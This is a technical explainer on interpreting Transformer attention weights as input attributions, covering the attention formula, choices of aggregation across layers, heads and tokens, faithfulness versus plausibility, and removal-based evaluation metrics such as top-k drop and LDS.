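# Using attention weights to explain model predictions

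## What attention weights are and what an explanation must do

Attention is an operation in neural networks that moves information between the positions of a sequence. The positions can hold words, patches of an image, or the vehicles around a car. For each position, the network computes a set of attention weights. These are shares between 0 and 1 that determine how much information the position takes from each of the others, and the network recomputes them for every input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network built around attention, and nearly all current large language models are Transformers.

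If the position that produces an answer gives 40% of its attention to one sentence, that sentence may account for a good part of the answer, but this does not follow from the way the network computes the weights. The weights appeal to people who want to know why a model gave a particular answer because they are part of the computation and there is one for every pair of positions. They also look like percentages of importance, since the weights each position gives out sum to 1.

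### One attention head, step by step

A Transformer for text splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model). An attention head, which is one self-contained attention computation, multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value represents the information itself. These descriptions are only memory aids, since nothing in training forces a query to correspond to anything a person could name.

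Take one position *i*, the query step, which is about to receive an update. The head compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position *j*, the key steps, by taking the dot product: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each of these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares, by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Finally the head adds up the value vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by its share:

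$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that query step *i* gives to key step *j*, and $o_i$ is the head's output at position *i*. Vaswani and colleagues write the same thing for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

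The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries a score of 8 or −8 would be ordinary before dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The exponentials of such undivided scores differ so much that one position would often get nearly all the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves training with almost no signal to learn from.

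Suppose $d_k = 4$ and a query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the keys of three positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scaled scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. If the first position is removed and the other two scores stay the same, the second position's weight rises from 0.24 to 0.73. Because each weight depends on the other positions' scores, a large weight can mean that a position fits the query well, or only that the others fit it worse.

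### Heads, layers and the attention tensor

A layer of a Transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different heads can draw on different positions. The original model had eight heads per layer. It joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. After the attention step, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The next layer repeats the procedure on the updated vectors.

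Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there. If *x* is the vector at some position before the attention step, the vector afterwards is *x* plus the attention output (the original model then rescales the sum). Through this residual connection, a position carries its earlier content forward along a path that the attention weights don't show. By an upper layer, the vector at position 7 also contains material that lower layers brought in from many other positions, so a weight on position 7 is a weight on that mixture, and only partly on the seventh word.

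Models that generate text from left to right also need a causal mask. During training the whole text is available at once, so without a mask a position could copy the next word it is supposed to predict. The mask sets the score of every later position to −∞ before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of exactly 0 because the exponential of −∞ is 0. The first token therefore gives all its weight to itself, and the tenth divides its weight among the first ten positions. Earlier tokens can also receive weight from more positions, since each token is available only to itself and the positions after it.

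All attention weights from one run of a model form the attention tensor, a four-dimensional table written A[layer, head, query step, key step]. The entry A[5, 2, 40, 7] is the share of attention that query step 40 gives to key step 7 in head 2 of layer 5. The entries for a fixed layer, head and query step form a row, and every row sums to 1. Columns can have very different sums. Over a text of *n* tokens, a key step can receive almost nothing in one head and a total close to *n* in another. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, run on 1,000 tokens, produces just over a billion weights (about half of them zeros if the model has a causal mask), which is too many for anyone to read directly. People who want an explanation usually want a short ranking of their inputs.

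### What an explanation has to get right

An attribution ranks input entities by scoring each one's contribution to an output. An entity may be a word, sentence, document, sensor or vehicle, and it occupies one or more key steps. Attention weights are only one of many possible starting points for computing these scores, so "contribution" needs a definition that is independent of the scores. The usual choice is influence, which is how much removing the entity from the input changes the model's output.

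Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction. For an attribution, this means that the high scores fall on the inputs the output really depends on. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

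Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging whether an explanation is faithful by asking people to rate it or by checking whether it helps them make better decisions. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions are not enough either, because a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against scoring explanations by the words that human annotators consider important, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

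Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a heatmap, which colours each part of the input by its score, as a testable claim. They include attention heatmaps, even though defenders of attention had called it interpretable by design, a view that papers from 2019 had already cast doubt on. Heatmaps also rely on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently, which is doubtful for a phrase like "not bad", where each word's effect depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on several kinds of explanation, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and researchers rely on proxies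 with different assumptions, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

### Influence is different from support

When a language model answers from documents, readers often want to know which document an answer "comes from". The question has two meanings. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call an attribution contributive if it identifies the sources that caused the model to write a statement, and corroborative if it identifies sources that support the statement. (They took the terms from earlier work on citations.)

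An input can influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe this happening when a model misreads a fact. If an article gives the length of a bridge as 900 feet and the model answers that the bridge is 900 metres long, no sentence in the article supports the answer. But the sentence about the 900 feet produced it, and a user who wants to find the error needs to see that sentence.

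Conversely, a passage can support an answer without influencing it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a question about pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. The context includes a passage which correctly states that df.append() works in version 1.x, and the model's answer agrees with it. But the model may have learned the same fact in training, in which case deleting the passage changes nothing and the passage receives a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the scores. They want credit to go to the knowledge that a passage carries, and they point out that a low score could equally well mean that the passage is irrelevant. Their worry about users is fair, because a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.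 But if influence means the effect of removal, a score near zero is correct here.

Whether a source supports a statement does not depend on the model that produced it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if a different model had produced the same output, the same supporting sources would still apply. Influence is specific to one model and one run, so a correct citation reveals little about how the model arrived at its statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested systems that retrieve documents and cite them, and found that up to 57% of the citations were unfaithful. In such cases the model answers from what it learned in training and cites a document that happens to agree.

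Attention weights are computed while the model produces its answer, so using them to explain the answer means claiming that they show what influenced it. The attention formula doesn't guarantee that they do. A head could give the pandas passage a large weight even when the answer would have been the same without that passage.

### How attention came to be read as explanation

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to machine translation to make it more accurate. Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. The new network instead kept one vector per source word. For each word of the translation, it computed softmax weights over these vectors and used the weighted sum. On English-to-French translation, the BLEU score, a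 standard measure of translation quality, rose from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

Bahdanau and colleagues also drew the weights as a grid of grey squares, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Most of the bright squares lay on the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. Where the order differed, the bright squares moved off the diagonal. For "European Economic Area", the French word "zone" lined up with "Area", and the next two French words lined up with "Economic" and then "European". They read the grid as showing which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Their four grids were appealing because they matched what a bilingual reader would have drawn, which is evidence of plausibility.

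The agreement is looser than those grids suggest. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of a conventional word-alignment program and found that the weights can match neither the program's alignments nor intuition. This may be partly because each source vector in the 2014 network summarised the entire sentence with an emphasis on one word and its neighbours, so a weight on the vector for "Area" was never a weight on that word alone.

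By then, pictures of attention weights had spread to other fields. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a network to write captions for photographs and laid its attention weights over the image as bright patches, one map per word, to show what the model "sees". They included maps for wrong captions, such as one about a woman holding a clock. This is a sensible use of the maps, since nothing in the photograph supports a false caption and the only thing left to look for is what caused it. But the evidence for the maps was a set of examples, and the paper measured only the quality of the captions.

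In medicine, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, went further and designed the network around its explanation. RETAIN predicts heart failure from a patient's earlier visits, using records from a health system with about 264,000 patients and 14 million visits. It gives each visit *j* one attention weight $\alpha_j$, plus a vector $\beta_j$ that weights the details within the visit. The rest of the network is simple enough that the score for a diagnosis splits exactly into one term for each medical code *k*:

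$$\text{contribution}_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\left(\beta_j \odot w_k\right) x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ records whether the code occurred, $w_k$ is the code's learned vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and *W* converts the result into a score. The weight $\alpha_j$ is only one factor in the product, and Choi and colleagues note that on its own it shows which visit was influential "but not why". The simpler design lost almost no accuracy. RETAIN scored 0.8705 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network. However, the formula holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, while in the running model they also depend on the patient's record. If a code acts mainly by shifting attention towards another visit, the formula leaves that effect out. Choi and colleagues illustrate the method with one patient, whose old skin complaints contributed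 little and whose recent heart problems contributed a lot. A doctor would have said the same, so this example too shows mainly that the explanation is plausible.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from camera images and tested whether the areas highlighted in its attention maps affected its predictions. They grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image, and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On one dataset 62% of the blobs made no real difference, and on another 58%. They attribute this to attention passing on everything that might matter, so that trees and bushes are highlighted because road signs often stand in such places, even though later stages of the network then find no sign there. They still considered the maps suitable as explanations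 once the spurious blobs had been filtered out. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes adding the same kind of attention to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, but reports that the resulting maps were too vague to make the model more interpretable.

All of these networks had a single attention stage, so it was clear which weights to draw. The Transformer has many attention stages. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they printed a few attention patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. But their basic translation model has 48 heads (six layers of eight) that connect the words of the source sentence to one another, another 48 that do the same for the translation, and 48 more that connect the translation to the source. Translating one sentence therefore produces 144 grids of weights, where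 the 2014 model produced one, and anyone who wants a single score per word has to decide how to combine them.

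## Summing attention into one score per input entity

The usual way to get one score per input is to sum or average the attention weights along the four axes of the attention tensor: layers, heads, query steps and key steps. Each axis requires a choice, and some choices can reverse a ranking. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, collected the options used for text classification, added a few more and counted (2 + *H*) × (2 + *M*) × 4 combinations for a model with *M* layers of *H* heads. The basic version of BERT, a 2018 Transformer that underlies many text classifiers, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 784 candidate explanations for a single prediction, all computed from the same run of the model.

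Many of these combinations are settings of one formula. For an entity *E* that occupies one or more key steps *j*, the entity score is

$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{lh}\sum_{i \in Q} w_i \sum_{j \in E} A[l,h,i,j]$$

The innermost sum adds the attention weights that query step *i* gives to all of the entity's key steps in one head. The next sum runs over the set *Q* of included query steps and multiplies each step's total by $w_i$. The factor $c_{lh}$ sets how much head *h* of layer *l* contributes, and a value of 0 excludes that head. The term $n_E$ is 1 if the score sums over the entity's key steps, or $|E|$, the number of those steps, if it averages over them.

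Summing and averaging over heads give the same ranking, because averaging only divides every score by the same number. Mylonas and colleagues left the sum out of their catalogue for this reason. The same holds for layers and query steps. Dividing by $n_E$ can change the ranking, because $n_E$ differs from one entity to the next.

If the factors average over query steps, heads and layers, and $n_E$ is 1, the scores of everything the query steps can attend to add up to 1, because every row of the tensor does. A score's meaning therefore depends on how much else is in the input. A score of 0.1 is average among ten entities and high among a hundred. A fixed cut-off for the road users around a car, for example, would be stricter on a crowded street than on a quiet one.

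### Two published recipes

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, look for the texts in a long prompt that led a language model to a harmful answer. The baseline they start from, and later improve on, takes the mean along every axis. With *L* layers, *H* heads and the tokens of the answer as the query steps *Q*, the score of a text *E* is

$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|Q|\,|E|}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in E} A[l,h,i,j]$$

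This is the general formula with $c_{lh} = 1/(LH)$, $w_i = 1/|Q|$ and $n_E = |E|$. It gives the average weight between a token of the text and a token of the answer.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also average over the answer's tokens, but they add up the weights within each source (their word for an input entity) and keep the heads apart:

$$f_{lh}(E) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in E} A[l,h,i,j]$$

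The result is one number per head for each source, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 1,024 numbers per source. To get a single score, the method multiplies each number by a head coefficient learned from removal experiments and adds up the products. If all the coefficients had the same positive value, the method would rank the sources as a plain sum does, and the baseline of Wang and colleagues would differ from that sum only by dividing by $|E|$.

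### A worked example

Suppose a model has one layer with two heads, and its answer depends on two query steps. The input contains an entity A with three key steps (a1, a2, a3), an entity B with one key step (b), and a start token S with one key step (s). The weights are:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, query step 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Head 1, query step 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
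| Head 2, query step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Head 2, query step 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Adding up all the weights for A gives 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 1.35. B gets 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.10 = 1.05, and S gets 1.60. The three totals add up to 4 because the weights in each of the four rows add up to 1. By this count, A matters more than B.

Dividing each total by the entity's number of key steps changes A's score to 0.45 and leaves B's at 1.05, so B now scores more than twice as high as A. Both rankings come from the same twenty weights. The table shows these two results and several other ways of aggregating, which the rest of the section discusses.

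| Way of aggregating | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over everything | 1.35 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| Mean per key step, sum over the rest | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| Sum, query step 1 only | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Sum, query step 2 only | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Sum, head 1 only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Sum, head 2 only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Larger of the two heads at each query step, then sum | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
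| Sum over query steps, then larger of the two heads | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

Keeping the heads separate, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, shows that A's lead in the plain sum comes from head 1. Their feature for A is 0.30 in head 1 and 0.375 in head 2, and for B it is 0.15 and 0.375. Because the head 2 values are equal, only head 1's coefficient affects the order of A and B. A scores higher than B if that coefficient is positive and lower if it is negative.

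The start token, S, has the largest total although it has no content worth ranking. This is common in real models, where such attention sinks receive much weight whatever the text. Leaving S out of the list doesn't change the order of the others. Rescaling each row so that the remaining weights sum to 1 is a separate choice, and it increases the influence of rows that had most of their weight on S. In the example, rescaling raises A's share of the combined weight on A and B from 56% to 60%.

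### Which query steps count

A classifier such as BERT bases its decision on a single summary token at the start of the text. Explanations of such models usually use only that token's row of attention weights, the ones it gives to every other token. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) do the same in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, their mathematical analysis of a small text classifier, because the classifier's output depends on no other query.

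In the last layer of a deeper classifier, too, only the summary token's row of attention weights can affect the decision, because the other rows update positions whose outputs are never used. An average over all query steps in that layer therefore consists almost entirely of weights that cannot have affected the decision. In lower layers, the other rows can matter, because information that a word's position takes in there can reach the summary token later.

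Mylonas and colleagues tested three alternatives to the summary token's row: the mean weight each token receives from all positions, the largest weight it receives from any position, and the summary token's column, which holds the weights that the other tokens give to the summary token. It's hard to see why the column should work, since its weights control what the other tokens take from the summary token, not what it takes from them. For each text, they found which combination agreed best with the words or sentences that human annotators had marked as decisive. The summary token's row was part of the best combination in 43% of cases and its column in 24%. With four options, chance would give each about 25%, so the column's share is weak evidence in its favour. Agreement with annotators is also mainly evidence of plausibility, and only indirectly of influence on the prediction.

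When a language model writes an answer, there is a row of attention weights for every output token. Averaging all the rows addresses what the answer as a whole drew on, but it counts "the" and "of" as much as a name or a number. In the worked example, B scores higher than A at query step 1 (0.85 to 0.45), and A scores higher than B at query step 2 (0.90 to 0.20). If the first step produces a name and the second a year, the name may have come from B and the year from A. The combined totals, 1.35 for A and 1.05 for B, don't show this difference. For a user who doubts the year, only the second step's scores are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly address this problem by treating each sentence of an answer as a separate target.

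It is also easy to pick the wrong row for an output token. A language model computes its next token at the last position processed so far, so the fifth token of an answer comes from the fourth token's row. The fifth token's own row can only affect later tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define their weights by the step that generates each token, while Wang and colleagues' definition, read literally, uses the positions that hold the answer's tokens. For a long answer, the two sets of rows differ only at the ends, but for a one-token answer they have no row in common.

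### Long and short entities

Documents, sentences and names differ in length, and softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero. The summed weight therefore grows with length even when the text is irrelevant. Suppose each token in a 100-token passage gets a weight of 0.002, and each token in a five-token sentence gets 0.03. The passage has the larger sum (0.20 against 0.15), although each token in the sentence has fifteen times the weight.

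The mean has the opposite fault, because surrounding text with low weights dilutes the score. If the five tokens of the decisive sentence are in a paragraph with 95 others that get 0.002 each, the paragraph's mean is only 0.0034, even though the sentence's weights are the same.

Whether to sum or average depends on what the score is for. A sum is the more natural starting point for predicting influence if the tokens' effects add up, since removing a long passage removes all of its tokens. Sums also stay consistent when the units change, since a paragraph's score equals the total of its sentences' scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned their head coefficients with single tokens as sources and found that the same coefficients worked well for whole sentences. This is some support for summing within an entity, though they did not set out to compare it with averaging. A mean is more useful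 for someone who wants to know where to start reading, since the passages with the most weight per word score highest. Mylonas and colleagues use a mean for their sentence scores.

Even when every score is a sum, the ranking depends on how the input is divided. If A's three key steps count as three entities, each scores 0.45 and B comes first with 1.05. If they count as one entity, they score 1.35 and beat B. The same thing happens on a smaller scale within words, since a rare surname may take four tokens and a common one only one. Anyone comparing scores should therefore divide the input into units of similar length where possible. In their tests with hidden instructions, Wang and colleagues split the context into 100-word segments, and with such segments sums and means give almost the same ranking.

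They also use a compromise between the two. They observed that the weight within a text tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and suspect that the model gathers information about the sentence there. The remaining weights seemed to be mostly noise. Their improved score therefore averages only the *K* tokens of a text that receive the most attention, with *K* = 5 by default:

$$\text{score}_K(E) = \frac{1}{\min(K, |E|)}\sum_{j \in R_E} a_j$$

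Here $a_j$ is token *j*'s weight averaged over layers, heads and output tokens, and $R_E$ is the set of the *K* tokens in *E* with the largest $a_j$. In one setting, using only these tokens raised precision (the share of flagged texts that were malicious) by 10% and recall (the share of malicious texts that were flagged) by 7% over the plain mean. Values of *K* between 5 and 10 worked best. Filler no longer dilutes the score, but long texts keep a small advantage because the five largest of 500 weights tend to be higher than the five largest of 20, even if the weights are random.

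Some models avoid the problem by design. In *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019) studied a memory network, an older architecture that stores each fact in a memory cell with one key. Because a short database entry and a long sentence each have only one key, summing and averaging the attention give the same score.

### Mean or maximum over heads

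According to Lopardo and colleagues, the two most common ways to combine heads are to take the mean or the maximum of each token's attention weights across heads. They warn that the results can be very different. The mean is high for tokens that get a fair amount of weight in many heads, and the maximum is high for tokens that get a lot of weight in at least one.

If one head out of twelve gives the relevant word a high weight and the others put their weight elsewhere, the mean over heads divides that head's contribution by twelve, while the maximum keeps it. But the maximum also keeps the peaks of heads that don't affect the prediction. The more heads a model has, the more likely it is that some head gives a high weight to any given token, and a maximum over 1,024 heads may reflect little else. Lopardo and colleagues found that in their one-layer classifier, the mean correlates with some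 scores based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a token's vector, but the maximum does not. This makes sense because the classifier's output is itself an average over its heads, but they caution that the result need not hold for deeper models. In their example of a film review, both the mean and the maximum ranked "popular" highest, while none of the other methods did.

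Taking a maximum over heads also makes the order of operations matter, whereas sums can be taken in any order. In the worked example, taking the larger of the two heads' values for each weight and then summing gives 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B. Summing over the query steps first and then taking the larger head's total gives 0.75 for both. A paper that reports only "the maximum over heads" leaves the order unclear.

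Averaging assumes that all heads are equally informative, which is often wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the attention weights of three heads in Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, for a question about a football match. One head in layer 19 gives high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the field-goal distances in the answer. The other two heads, in layers 6 and 25, give high weights to parts of the match report that seem irrelevant. The token with the highest average weight over all heads is seemingly arbitrary.

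When Mylonas and colleagues looked up the best way to combine heads for each text, the mean over heads was best in 27% of cases, more often than any other option. Multiplying the heads together was best in 1%. The remaining 72% or so was split among the twelve single heads. The sixth head was best in 10% of cases and each of the others in 5 to 7%, so no single head was a good choice in general. The best head for a given text can only be identified by comparing the results with the annotations.

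### Last layer or all layers

For text classification, Mylonas and colleagues describe the most common method as averaging over heads, averaging over layers and taking the summary token's row. Their own search program starts from this combination. Other fields use other methods. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on models that mostly combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. They list using only the final layer among the most common ways to explain such models with attention. Of the attention-based studies they describe, six plot weights from the last layer, including ones on predicting heart failure and on explaining a driving system's decisions, and two others average over several layers.

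Three of the studies leave some part of the aggregation unstated. One, on detecting depression from health records, displays the last layer with BertViz, a program for viewing attention, but doesn't specify how it combined the heads. Another reports "top attention scores" without saying how it calculated them, and a third shows a heatmap of protein sequences without explaining how it combined multiple attention grids into one. Because the ranking can depend so much on these choices, a reader can't tell what such a picture shows or reproduce it.

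One reason to use the last layer is that it is closest to the output and works with the most abstract features. But by then each key position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, so a high weight on a full stop may be a weight on the whole sentence before it. In the first layer, each key position still represents its own token, but the information the model takes from it must pass through all the later layers before it can affect the answer. Averaging over all layers mixes both kinds of weight without following the path between them. Rollout and related methods are designed to follow that path.

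If head 1 in the worked example is in the lower layer and head 2 is in the last, scoring from the last layer alone gives A and B 0.75 each and S 0.50. The start token falls from first place in the full sum to last, and A no longer leads B.

Sydorova and colleagues compared attention weights from different passes of their memory network, which goes through its stored facts three times before it answers. Each pass has its own attention weights and starts from the previous pass's result, so the passes are loosely comparable to layers. For each question, they mixed the real facts with fake ones from an unrelated question, after checking that the network could not find the answer from the fake facts alone. An explanation scored a hit if its top-ranked fact was real. Over 2,661 questions that the network answered correctly, the hit rate was 69% for weights from the first pass, 78% for the average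 over the three passes, and 80% for the last pass, compared with 55% for a random choice. The difference between the last pass and the average was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the result is mainly evidence against using the first pass alone. Removing each fact in turn and measuring the effect raised the hit rate to 97%, a much larger gain than from any choice of pass.

Mylonas and colleagues found that averaging over BERT's layers was the best option for 36% of the texts they examined. Among single layers, the first was most often the best option, for 10% of the texts. For DistilBERT, a smaller version with six layers, the last layer was the most successful single layer, at 13%. These results give little reason to prefer the first or last layer in general.

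These choices matter more on some tasks than on others. Mylonas and colleagues also scored rankings by removing tokens and checking whether the highly ranked ones changed BERT's prediction the most. On pairs of sentences that agree or contradict each other, the common recipe scored 0.246 and the best fixed combination scored 0.453. On abstracts from cancer research, the two scored 0.239 and 0.240.

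### Scores that are never negative

When all the factors are non-negative, none of these methods can produce a negative score. As Lopardo and colleagues point out, even an entity that made the model less likely to give its answer gets a positive score. In a negative film review, a word of praise and a word of blame may both rank high, and the scores don't show which is which.

Mylonas and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the numbers before the softmax, which can be negative. With the common recipe, this approach came last in their removal test on all the BERT datasets, and many of its explanations contained only negative scores. This is unsurprising, because only the differences between the numbers in a row affect the weights. The sign of a single number therefore doesn't show whether a token counted for or against the prediction.

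### Getting hold of the weights

Aggregating the weights takes very little time. Mylonas and colleagues needed about 0.009 seconds per film review with one fixed combination, but 132 seconds to search for the best combination for each review, because every candidate had to go through the removal test. Memory is the greater difficulty for long inputs. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads that processes 8,192 tokens computes 32 × 32 × 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or about 69 billion. At two bytes each, they take up about 137 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on the graphics processors that Wang and colleagues used. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory needed.

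Ordinary use of a model doesn't require storing the attention weights, since each weight is no longer needed after the head multiplies it by a value vector. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention therefore process the attention matrix in blocks and never store all of it, so there is no attention tensor to read out afterwards.

However, an explanation needs only a small part of the tensor. For an answer of 100 tokens, the rows of the output tokens contain 32 × 32 × 100 × 8,192 weights, which take up about 1.7 GB. A classifier with a summary token needs only one row per head, which takes up 17 MB. A program also doesn't have to keep the rows for long, since it can process one layer at a time, add up the weights for each entity and discard the rest. For 50 passages, the features that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use would then amount to 51,200 numbers.

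They describe how to recover the weights when the fast code has not saved them. The program keeps the vectors that enter each layer, known as hidden states. For each head, it uses them to compute the queries of the output positions and the keys of all positions, then applies the softmax again to the rows it needs. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, their whole attribution step, including this recomputation, took less than half the time of one forward pass (running the model once over the text) and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, which gradient methods need. Methods that repeatedly remove parts of the input need at least 32 forward passes for similar quality.

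The attention rows can also be computed after the original run. Wang and colleagues append the finished answer to the prompt and run the model once on both to get the rows for the whole answer. Long contexts still need a lot of memory. With Llama-3.1-8B and a context of 30,000 tokens, their averaging baseline used 74.8 GB of graphics memory, and the full attention tensor would have taken about 1.8 TB.

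Computing these scores requires the model's attention weights, which companies that offer closed models such as GPT-5 do not expose. Wang and colleagues use a stand-in. They give the prompt and the closed model's answer to Llama-3.1-8B and aggregate the weights that it computes. With their improved method, this worked well for planted instructions. The instructions led GPT-5 to give the attacker's answer in 60% of cases, and in none after the five highest-scoring texts were removed. Such instructions are a favourable case for a stand-in because they are written to affect any model that reads them. When two models would use the same context differently, the weights of one are a poor guide to what influenced the other.

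## Testing a ranking by removing inputs

Since one run of a model can yield hundreds of different rankings, researchers need a way to compare them. The usual test is to remove some of the inputs, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. If a ranking reflects influence, removing high-scoring inputs should change the output more than removing low-scoring ones.

### The top-k drop

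For a language model, the test uses the probability of the original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer after the removal. The experimenter feeds it the old one and records how probable each token is, given the reduced context. The product of these probabilities is tiny for a long answer, so it is easier to work with its logarithm. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the top-*k* drop as

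$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

*R* is the answer, *C* is the context, *Q* is the question, and $C_{-k}$ is the context without the *k* highest-scoring sources. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 means the answer became half as probable, and a drop of 2.30 means it became a tenth as probable.

A method gets a large top-*k* drop by putting influential sources in its top *k*. Their order doesn't matter, and neither do the scores of the remaining sources. For *k* = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which removes each source on its own and uses the resulting drop as its score. Critics of attention used leave-one-out as a benchmark in 2019. But it needs one run of the model per source, and it can do badly at larger *k*. Long answers also tend to have larger drops, because the logarithms add up over tokens, so a drop is only informative when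 compared with another method's drop on the same answers.

If the target is a statement in the middle of an answer, the earlier part of the answer stays in place, which can hide the removed input's influence. In the football example from the previous section, the model's answer first gives the shortest field goal as 21 yards and then lists all three distances. If someone removes the sentence about the 21-yard goal from the match report, the second "21" may remain probable because the model can copy it from its own previous sentence.

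### The linear datamodeling score

The top-*k* drop uses only the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also depends on the sizes of the scores. The experimenter removes several random sets of sources, adds up the scores of the sources that remain each time, and checks whether these sums put the removals in the same order as the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1),\dots,\hat f(v_m)\}\Big), \qquad \hat f(v) = \sum_i v_i\, s_i$$

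Each *v* is a list with a 1 for every source kept and a 0 for every source removed. $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer given only the kept sources, and $s_i$ is the score of source *i*. $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a method gives three sources A, B and C the scores 3, 1 and 0, and four random removals have these results:

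| Sources kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 |

The LDS is 0.6. The errors come from B, which makes the answer less likely but has a positive score. If B's score were −1, the sums would be 2, 3, −1 and 0, and the LDS would be 1, but a plain sum of attention weights cannot be negative.

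The LDS rewards scores that add up correctly. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context has 98 sentences, two of which account for most of the answer, and removing both has about the same effect as the two single removals put together. Additive scores work well there. When they tested attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, the results were close to those of their own removal-based method for Llama-3-8B but poor for Phi-3-mini. (Their later method with learned head coefficients does better on both measures.)

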